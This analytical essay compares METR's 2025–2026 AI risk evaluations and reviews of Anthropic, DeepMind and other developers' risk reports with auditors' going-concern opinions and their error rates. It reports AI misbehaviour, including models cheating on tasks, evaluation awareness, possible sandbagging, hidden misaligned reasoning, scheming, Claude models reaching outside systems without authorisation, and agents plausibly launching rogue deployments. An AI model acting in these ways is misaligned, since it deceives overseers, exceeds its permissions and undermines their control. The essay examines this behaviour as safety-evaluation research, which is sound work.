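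The hardest case is GPT-5.6 Sol, on which METR (2026) reported on 26 June, after the forecast period. But if OpenAI had the model 60 days earlier, as METR's allowance assumes, it existed in late April. The estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. According to a July 2026 report in eWeek, the horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The lower figure is below even the 13 hours 25 minutes that METR had projected for April, while the higher one is far beyond what the test can measure. In November 2025, the same choice had changed the estimate by about an hour.

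Anthropic's models improved faster, although the forecast did not apply to them. In February, the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already above the April projection. METR corrected a statistical mistake on 3 March, and two days later *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a figure of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and put it at 16 hours or more. When METR added that model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so this result cannot show whether Mythos Preview had passed 20 hours. Anyone who had taken the OpenAI verdict as a forecast for the whole industry would have had much less margin than METR intended.

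A change in METR's test makes the comparison even harder. In January 2026, METR expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*). The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. The new tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. They raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. If the November ceiling of 20 hours on the old test rose by the same percentages, it would be between about 22 and 31 hours on the new one. This makes it more likely that OpenAI's models stayed below the ceiling.

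METR also estimated faster growth on the new test, with a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with 109 on the old test. At 89 days, the simple calculation from 2 hours 42 minutes gives about 15 hours by the end of April, which is more than METR's worst case. This suggests that METR's projection was less extreme than the label "97.5th percentile" implies, though it doesn't prove the projection wrong, because the calculation mixes the two tests and uses models from several developers. The percentile covered the uncertainty within METR's statistical model, which only partly accounted for the choice of tasks and of years to include.

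METR's staff were also surprised. On 14 January, Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a time horizon of about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below roughly 40 hours. By 5 March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn METR's horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes into about 6 hours or about 31. METR's verdict depended on this less stable quantity because it compared a horizon with a fixed ceiling.

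In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An evaluator who extends a straight line through past doublings of the time horizon assumes that such differences will not matter.

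### A missed forecast and a wrong verdict

If an OpenAI model had clearly passed 20 hours in April 2026, METR's capability forecast would have failed, but its risk verdict could still have been right. METR considered the 20-hour ceiling too low for a catastrophe, and it never identified the level at which the danger would begin. Models could also have stayed below 20 hours and been dangerous anyway, if METR had misjudged how much ability a catastrophe requires or had considered the wrong threats.

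Later evidence mostly supports METR on the first threat model. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its central estimate, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounted for most of the increase. The speedup was still far from tenfold half a year after the forecast period, even with much stronger models.

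The two numbers measure slightly different things. METR's threat model concerned the speed of researchers, while the assessment concerned the speed of progress, which also depends on computing power. Researchers could become much more than twice as fast while progress only doubles. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

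METR's choice of threat models looks weaker in hindsight. In 2026 it concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Unlike agents in rogue replication, these would run on the developer's own computers, so they would not have to pay for their own or hide from the police. This scenario is closer to the sabotage inside a developer that METR had left out in November. The 2026 finding does not contradict the "very low" verdict, which concerned takeover, but METR had reached that verdict mainly by ruling out two other routes.

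No AI takeover happened in those six months, but that would have been likely even if the risk had been many times higher than METR believed, so it is weak evidence that "very low" was correct.

### "If trends hold"

METR's verdict applied only if no exceptional breakthrough in algorithms or especially large increase in computing power broke the trend, and METR said it could not rule out either. A US auditor may not make a going-concern warning conditional, and so would have had to decide whether a break was likely. METR left that question open but said it hoped to assess the chance of a break with developers in future.

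The omission can matter more than the rest of the analysis. The overall risk is

P(catastrophe) = P(trend holds) × P(catastrophe if it holds) + P(trend breaks) × P(catastrophe if it breaks)

METR judged only the risk of catastrophe if the trend holds. Suppose, for illustration, that this risk is 0.1%, that the risk if the trend breaks is 2%, and that the trend has a 10% chance of breaking. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%. This is almost three times the risk if the trend holds, and about two-thirds of it comes from the possibility that the trend breaks, which METR's verdict does not cover.

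A condition can also make a forecast impossible to refute. If a model had far exceeded the ceiling, METR could have said either that its forecast had failed or that the trend had broken, because it did not specify how large a breakthrough or increase in computing power would count as a break. An auditor whose forecast depends on a company getting a loan can at least check later whether the company got it. When Claude Opus 4.6 arrived two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, the estimated horizon rose from about five hours to about 12, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the confidence interval for the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the increase could have been anywhere from almost nothing to thirteenfold.

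METR partly recognized this problem, writing that forecasts should ideally specify inputs, such as calendar time or computing power, so that they do not exclude surprising results by definition. The six-month period specified calendar time. A limit on the growth in OpenAI's training compute would have specified an input for the rest of the condition, at least if OpenAI had agreed to disclose whether it had exceeded the limit.

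### What evaluators can still measure

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents METR's new measurements, which used much longer tasks and some that call for judgment.

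The length of tasks that AI models can complete has continued to grow for tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling every 3.6 months. METR estimated most of the human completion times for the new tasks because few people have been timed doing them.

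The November 2025 argument therefore no longer works for the best models. A working week is about 40 hours, twice the old ceiling. At the reported rate, the horizon would grow to roughly 127 hours in another six months, or about three working weeks, before allowing for error. To call the risk low on these grounds, METR would have to explain why a model that can do three weeks of programming is still not dangerous. It would also need tasks long enough to test whether the projection was wrong.

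The results on judgment are more reassuring but much harder to extrapolate. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers graded them and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This weakness is evidence against the first threat model, because AI is unlikely to make researchers ten times faster if it cannot yet choose a good experiment.

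An evaluator cannot easily predict how long the weakness will last. A year earlier the models' designs had been "clearly below the bar", and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". Those grades show improvement, but they have no units, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. There are also few such tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish. METR's clearest trend is therefore for programming tasks with checkable answers, while automating research may depend more on judgment.

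Data from developers might fill some of the gap. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that estimates based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what models do at work. At 80% success, the estimated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This agrees with METR's view in 2025 that tests overstate practical ability, though such large ratios also suggest that the estimates and the internal figures measure different things. Messy work inside a company often depends on knowledge that a model does not have, and the model might do better once someone supplies it.

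METR itself now relies less on extrapolation. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, how much AI is speeding up its research, and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. An outside evaluator can measure a time horizon with a public model and a set of tasks, but the developer holds most of the evidence on these questions.

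## Judging a developer's own risk assessment

The developer can also write a risk report explaining why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the evaluator can judge whether the evidence supports that conclusion. Going-concern work is divided in the same way, with managers assessing whether the company will survive and the auditor evaluating their assessment. In both fields, the insiders start with far more information than the people who check their work.

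Managers and auditors, however, follow rules that someone else wrote about how far ahead they must look and when they may count on a rescue plan. A developer largely decides for itself which threats to cover and what would count as a high risk. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra worried that talk of auditing such claims is premature.

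In five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR judged risk reports by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### Agreement on "very low but not negligible"

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as practice for reports that Anthropic's safety policy might later require. They judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models would act on their own, against their developer's wishes, and so contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They called this sabotage risk, which excluded harm that people do with a model's help, such as making a biological weapon.

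Bowman and colleagues considered nine ways in which sabotage could happen. In one, a model poisons the training data of its successors, and in another it skews decisions inside a government. They also made three general claims that counted against all nine:

- Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks, especially if it had to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
- On complex tasks it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone told it to.
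- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one interaction to the next.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by another team inside the company, and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. METR questioned staff about possible weak points, asking how they had checked the accuracy of their monitors, what they had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It also had its own measurements of the models' time horizons.

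METR then graded 16 of Anthropic's claims on the quality of the information, the rigour of the reasoning and how far METR agreed. It agreed with 14 and "mostly" agreed with the other two, which were that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning and that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR never used its worst grade, "critical", which it reserved for a flaw serious enough to make it significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion.

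METR's main objection concerned reasoning that a model does not write down. Anthropic had looked for signs of bad intentions in Opus 4's reasoning traces, but METR thought the model could do significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, aimed at ends its developer does not want, without this becoming obvious in Anthropic's tests. METR considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models, and did not think a model with such limited abilities could pose a serious sabotage risk this way. Its agreement with Anthropic therefore depended partly on Opus 4 being fairly incompetent, a reassurance that would weaken with each new model.

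METR also raised smaller objections. Anthropic had argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be less capable, because people would then use it less and give it fewer chances for sabotage. METR replied that a model might still do so to avoid detection until it had a better opportunity. It also advised Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what finding would change the conclusion. Readers of the verdict on Harrow Pumps would know this, because the verdict depended entirely on whether a second bank would lend.

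An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report in the meantime. Auditors also get their clients to correct errors before publication, but readers of the finished accounts do not usually learn how many there were.

In its October 2025 review, METR agreed in the summary that the risk was "low" and in the body that it was "very low". This inconsistency came to matter ten months later, when Anthropic changed one of its ratings from one of these terms to the other.

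### Agreement that depends on other evidence

In February 2026, Anthropic made much the same claim about Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. METR again saw an unredacted copy of the report and agreed, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was less satisfied with the argument this time, and thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

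METR was most concerned that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, might have improved the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and checks for misaligned behaviour. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not, by the time of the review, been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic demonstration of new abilities. That evidence came from outside the report.

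A few weeks of public use without a major incident are good evidence that a model does not cause such incidents often, but poor evidence that it will not cause a rare disaster. Suppose a model causes major incidents at random, once a year on average. The chance of seeing none in four weeks is e^(−4/52), or about 93%, so the quiet period hardly distinguishes this model from a harmless one. If the model caused one incident a week on average, the chance would be about 2%. Evaluators can learn more from those weeks about a model's abilities, because many users are trying to find out what it can do.

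A period with no known incidents may also include some that nobody has noticed yet. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real third party's systems during a test in January (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, went further in separating the conclusion from the case for it. This review concerned a different danger, the automation of research and development by AI. Anthropic had claimed a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating R&D in any domain. But Opus 4.6 had done so well on the company's tests that they could no longer show how close it was to being able to automate R&D. According to the review, Anthropic's case therefore rested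 mainly on a survey of 16 staff about their use of the model.

METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also found that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Even if the 16 people had been a random sample and had all given the same reassuring answer, up to about 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in such a small sample.

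The argument also had a larger gap. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before automating all of it, and that this speedup could also contribute to a catastrophe. Showing that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher would not rule out such a speedup.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of what had emerged since Opus 4.6 was released, including the results of METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key domain.

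That verdict is unusually informative because readers learn both how worried to be and how far to trust the developer's reasoning next time. An auditor who finds management's forecast weak can also ask for better evidence or gather it independently. If that evidence is reassuring, the auditor issues a clean report with no going-concern warning, and investors may never learn that the forecast was weak.

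In both March and May, METR published one review of Anthropic's original report and another of a revised version. It recommended the review of the original to readers. The criticism therefore stays public even after the developer improves its argument, which is an advantage over a process in which outsiders see only the corrected text.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's next risk report, released on 14 August 2026, covered models up to 15 July. It raised the rating for risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Two weeks before the report, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' real systems. A configuration error had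 connected the models to the open internet during tests that they had been told were simulations.

Readers could easily make too much of the change. Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", and the models were different. The August report covered Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable unreleased model, called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff were using heavily. Comparing the two ratings therefore doesn't show how much of the increase came from the new models and how much from what Anthropic had learned about the old ones.

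Other ratings moved less clearly. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post written from a cybersecurity standpoint, noted that Anthropic had also become more pessimistic about known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The same post described the rating for automated R&D as unchanged at "low", though held with less conviction. But in May, METR had reviewed a claim that this risk was "very low".

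The new argument about misalignment was more elaborate than the one from 2025. Anthropic still claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but its *Risk Report* (2026) also contains separate claims about misalignment known to the company, misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects everything a model does. Anthropic called the last kind "very unlikely", but added that if it existed, the company's safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

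Multiplying the chance of severe hidden misalignment by the chance that the safeguards fail to prevent a catastrophe gives an upper limit on the risk from this source. If those chances were 2% and 40%, for example, the risk would be at most 0.8%. If new evidence raised the first figure to 6%, the limit would triple to 2.4%, although many people would still call 6% "very unlikely". With safeguards this uncertain, the case for low risk depends mostly on the claim that the hidden misalignment does not exist.

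Anthropic supported that claim with its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models in harmful ways, an analysis of how it had trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Among the limitations, it listed that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed, an objection METR had made in March.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic several times conceded a version of an objection without changing its conclusion. He also found it odd that cyberattacks were not among the main threats, given the incidents. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has powers over the company's governance, could have requested an outside review but had not done so when he wrote.

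METR reviewed the misalignment section in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

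This is much weaker support than METR had a year earlier, when it interviewed employees and asked for evidence on specific points. Accountants distinguish a "review", in which they mainly ask questions and analyse figures, from an audit, which gives more assurance. METR uses "review" for all five of its verdicts on Anthropic, so readers have to check each description to learn how much the evaluators saw.

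### A threshold that may already have been crossed

The November 2026 review was based on by far the most evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain them. METR did not ask to use the models itself.

The subject was again automated R&D. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for when AI's effect on research would start to cause concern, even though a catastrophe might still be far off. SiliconANGLE described the threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress compared with before AI began to speed up research. Anthropic said in the public report that the threshold had not yet been met, though it was less confident of this than before.

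The private report was less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa reported. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative for the public than "less than two".

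In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The measurements could not have settled whether the pace of improvement had doubled. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores showed Anthropic's models improving about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A threshold of exactly two falls near the middle of both ranges. An evaluator can report from these data that the pace has probably increased a good deal, but not whether it increased by a factor of 1.97 or 2.03.

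In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the speedup in their own work much higher, at about twelve times on average, Brinsa reported, and METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the staff were right, the overall pace of progress might only have doubled. Suppose 55% of a project's original time went to work that AI makes twelve times faster, and 45% to work that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for a training run to finish. The project would then take 0.45 + 0.55/12 of its original time, or about half.

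Breaching a loan covenant is a sign of distress, but an auditor may still conclude that the company will survive the year. If a company described a covenant as safe in the notes to its accounts but called a breach plausible in an internal memo, the auditor would have reason to object to the notes. METR's criticism of "less than two" was similar, because it concerned what Anthropic had told the public more than how dangerous the models were.

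Unlike company managers, who do not write the going-concern test they have to pass, Anthropic chose the early warning threshold itself. It disclosed that it had changed the threshold since its previous risk report. A developer can have good reasons to revise a threshold while the science is still developing. But an evaluator who only checks whether the developer has crossed its own threshold cannot tell readers whether that threshold is set at the right level.

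The review also came late, on 5 November, 113 days after the cut-off for the models it covered. At the rate Faisal reported, the length of tasks that models can complete would have doubled in that time. Auditors also often sign their reports two or three months after the date of the accounts, but a company rarely doubles in size in that time, and auditors have to consider what has happened since then.

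Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to take much of this on trust. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Publishing the evidence might therefore not have produced agreement, but it would have let others test METR's reading.

### Four companies at once

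In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment that did not start from a developer's own risk report. METR therefore did the work that accounting divides between a company's managers and its auditor. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then the public one about all four.

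METR assessed companies instead of a model, so it did not have to wait for a product launch. Much of the danger it had in mind could arise before a launch, when a developer's staff are using an unreleased model. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a rogue deployment, and organised its findings under means, motive and opportunity.

METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one robust enough to withstand serious efforts to find it and shut it down. Given how quickly capabilities were advancing, METR predicted that the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would "increase substantially in the coming months".

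This is closer to a going-concern warning than anything in the reviews of Anthropic, because METR made an unfavourable judgment about the near future without waiting for something to go wrong. But the prediction would be hard to score because "substantially" and "the coming months" are imprecise. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If that exercise used the same measures, it could show whether robustness had increased.

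The verdict covers the industry as a whole, which limits its use. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. If an auditor wrote that a group of four unnamed banks might have trouble paying depositors, a regulator would want to know more, and depositors would not know which bank to leave. But an industry-wide finding does help a government decide whether all developers need stricter rules, and a developer cannot easily dismiss it as a problem with one particular model.

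### A safety case from Google DeepMind

Like METR's work, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reviews a developer's argument. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The review examined a 2025 paper in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer does not want.

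The developer argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. Its tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If both claims are true, the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. A critic can challenge that conclusion by showing either that the model has both abilities or that severe harm does not require both.

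Barrett and colleagues directed much of their criticism at the first part. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers considered this an intuitive analogy with little evidence behind it and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, access to an important system whose ordinary checks failed was enough to cause the damage without any stealth.

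The examples cast some doubt on the claim but do not refute it. Both were accidents, while the safety case concerned deliberate harm. However, a scheming model might well disguise sabotage as a mistake. The Knight Capital loss was also below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The safety case did not contain that definition, so Barrett and colleagues had to supply it. They also could not tell whether Google had used the safety case in deciding to release the model, how long the argument was supposed to remain valid, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a research team or to a company of about 185,000 people that runs Search, Gmail and Android. Some of the abilities that would undermine the argument also make a model more useful, so the developer is presumably working to improve them.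 Barrett and colleagues recommended that a safety case state what behaviour would invalidate it, which resembles METR's advice to Anthropic to identify the critical evidence.

The reviewers nevertheless praised Google DeepMind for making an unusually explicit argument and for releasing its tests. They could not have found most of these problems in a vaguer document. They concluded overall that the concerns materially affected the scope of the safety case and its usefulness for decisions.

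Six people spent about one day a week on this work for three months, or roughly 600 hours in total, with little contact with the developer. KPMG spent more than 40,000 hours on its last audit of Silicon Valley Bank, though most of that went on matters other than the bank's survival. Outsiders with only a public document can test its definitions and logic quite thoroughly, and can look for ways to cause harm that the developer overlooked, but they cannot discover, as METR's reviewers did in November, that a private version is less confident than the public one.

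### How the verdicts compare with an auditor's

Between them, the reviewers gave several kinds of verdict. Each has a rough counterpart in auditing.

| Reviewer's judgment | Example | Nearest counterpart in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion is right, and the developer's evidence supports it | METR, October 2025 | Clean opinion with no warning |
| The conclusion is right, partly or mainly because of evidence from elsewhere | METR, March and May 2026 | The same clean opinion; the report may not reveal the weakness of management's case |
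| The conclusion is right, but a particular statement is doubtful | METR, November 2026 | Qualified opinion, which makes an exception for one matter |
| The argument has gaps that limit its use for decisions | Barrett and colleagues | No close match; if the missing evidence were important enough, a disclaimer |
| The conclusion is wrong | None of these reviews | A going-concern warning that management opposed; possibly an adverse opinion if the accounts were misleading |

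The October 2026 review is hard to classify because METR relied on the developer's own document to affirm that the risk was low, but also questioned its methods.

METR never rejected Anthropic's overall rating in the five reviews. The ratings may have been right, and METR gave reasons for thinking so each time. But someone who read only METR's overall verdicts would have learned almost nothing new from the last four reviews. Most of the information was in the objections. In May, METR found that Anthropic's evidence could not support its conclusion, and in November that the company might have passed a threshold it had publicly said it had not met.

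A US auditor has less freedom than an AI evaluator to agree with reservations, because a going-concern warning cannot be conditional. An unconditional warning leaves out detail, but lenders can act on it and researchers can count it. Describing a risk as "low, but the evidence is inadequate" reflects a difficult judgment more honestly, but is much harder to score afterwards.

A going-concern opinion also covers about the next year, while METR's latest review of Anthropic concerned models from the previous July. The October 2025 verdict did extend to later models, but only those similar enough to Opus 4 to fall within the scope Anthropic had defined. A single new model can fall outside that scope, and by February 2026 Anthropic was writing a new report for Opus 4.6.

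## How often going-concern opinions have been right

Researchers usually score going-concern opinions by checking which companies went bankrupt in the following year. They count a warning about a company that survived as a false warning (a Type I error), and a bankruptcy with no prior warning as a missed failure (a Type II error). In US studies, auditors have typically given no warning before 40% to 60% of bankruptcies, and 80% to 90% of the companies they warned about have survived the year.

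Two reviews bring together much of this research. The first, by Carson and colleagues (2013), found that 40% to 50% of the US companies that filed for bankruptcy between 2000 and 2010 had received no warning in the year before, and that 15.7% of surviving companies had received one, according to Gold and Pelja in *Essays on Corporate Distress and Bankruptcy*. Geiger, Gold and Wallage (2021) continued the review in *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty* with 172 studies that appeared up to September 2019. All but 19 used records of past audits rather than experiments, surveys or theory.

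The 15.7% and the 80% to 90% are compatible. Both count companies that survived after a warning, but Carson and colleagues' 15.7% is a share of all survivors, while the 80% to 90% is a share of all warned companies.

### A thousand distressed companies

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Of 1,000 companies in financial distress, 60 fail within a year. Auditors warn 220 of the 1,000.

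| | Failed | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | 33 | 187 | 220 |
| Not warned | 27 | 753 | 780 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

A year later, 187 of the 220 warnings (85%) looked wrong, and the auditors had missed 27 of the 60 failures (45%). Despite these error rates, the warnings were informative: 15% of warned companies failed, compared with about 3.5% of unwarned ones. If the auditors had chosen 220 companies at random, they would have caught about 13 failures instead of 33.

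Statisticians define the false positive rate as the share of survivors that received a warning, which here is 187 of 940, or about 20%. The 85% is the share of warnings that went to survivors. It also depends on the base rate of failure, so it can change even when auditors are equally good at telling failing companies from surviving ones. If auditors still warned 20% of survivors and caught 55% of failures, but 200 of the 1,000 companies failed instead of 60, only 59% of the warnings would look wrong. If 20 companies failed, 95% would.

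The share of warnings that prove right also depends on how many are issued. With 220 warnings and only 60 failures, at least 160 of the warned companies must survive. Even an auditor with perfect foresight who had to name 220 companies would therefore look wrong 73% of the time.

Counting correct opinions does not help much either. An auditor who never warned about any company would be correct for 940 of the 1,000, compared with 786 for the auditors in the example, even though readers would learn nothing from that auditor's opinions.

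### What studies in four countries found

Gold and Pelja studied US companies outside finance, and other studies have covered other countries and kinds of company. *An Analysis of Auditors' Going-Concern Reporting Accuracy in Private Firms* (Hardies, Vandenhaute and Breesch, 2018) examines distressed, unlisted Belgian companies. Bosman's *Accountability under pressure* traces the audit reports on bankrupt Dutch organisations that were legally required to have an audit. *Reward for failure*, by Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues, examines the 250 largest listed British companies that went into liquidation. *Auditor Expertise and Bank Failure* (2025) covers listed US banks. The table compares their results with Gold and Pelja's.

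| Study | Failures examined | Failures with no warning | Warned companies that did not fail within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and Pelja | 762 US bankruptcies, after audit reports from 2000 to 2019 | 40% | 95% |
| Hardies and colleagues | 1,375 Belgian private companies that ceased to exist, 2008–2013 | 69% | – |
| Bosman | 62 Dutch organisations with an audit report for the year before bankruptcy, 2012–2020 | 63% | 99% |
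| Brackley and colleagues | 250 British liquidations, 2010–2022 | 75% | – |
| *Auditor Expertise and Bank Failure* | US bank failures, 2002–2023 | 90% | 65% |

These figures vary so much partly because the researchers counted different things. Gold and Pelja's 95% is higher than the usual US range because they included repeated warnings, which made up 78% of the total. Their figures imply that about 12% of first-time warnings preceded a bankruptcy within the year, compared with about 3% of repeated ones. Much of the US research counts only first-time warnings. *#Fail* (Condie and Moon, 2025) is one example, and it found that 81% to 91% of warned companies survived, depending on the group.

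The 95% is a poor measure of auditors' skill. In Gold and Pelja's data, only about 0.5% of the companies without a warning filed for bankruptcy within a year, so a warned company was roughly nine times as likely to file. About 14% of the survivors had received a warning, close to the 15.7% in Carson and colleagues' review.

The Dutch figure of 99% depends heavily on the date from which bankruptcies are counted. Bosman counted from the date of the accounts, months before the auditor signed. Dutch auditors gave 2,716 warnings on the accounts for 2012 to 2018. Of the organisations warned, 20 went bankrupt in the first 12 months, 103 in the next 12 and 90 in the 12 after that, or about 8% over three years.

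Bosman also calculated a missed-failure rate of 0.03%, far below the 63% in the table. Both rates are based on the same 39 missed failures. The 63% is their share of the 62 bankrupt organisations that had filed an audit report for the preceding year. The 0.03% is their share of the roughly 138,000 audit reports without a warning, which is closer to the risk that an organisation with such a report will go bankrupt. It is low mainly because few audited organisations go bankrupt.

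Both calculations leave out most of the 572 bankrupt Dutch organisations that Bosman identified, because only about 11% had filed an audit report for their last year. Some auditors had seen the danger, but the public did not learn of it. For example, Deloitte privately warned the managers of the fashion company Mexx in June 2014, more than eight months before its bankruptcy, but the company then published only unaudited accounts. A creditor would have been wise to treat the missing audit report as a warning.

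In Belgium, Hardies and colleagues counted every distressed company that ceased to exist within a year of the date of its accounts. That included companies that merged or were bought, so some of the 69% were not failures in the ordinary sense. More troubling, the auditors were poor at giving a first warning, which is the one readers need most. Of the companies that disappeared, 87% of those with no warning the year before did so without one, compared with only 5% of those whose auditor had already given a warning and needed to repeat it.

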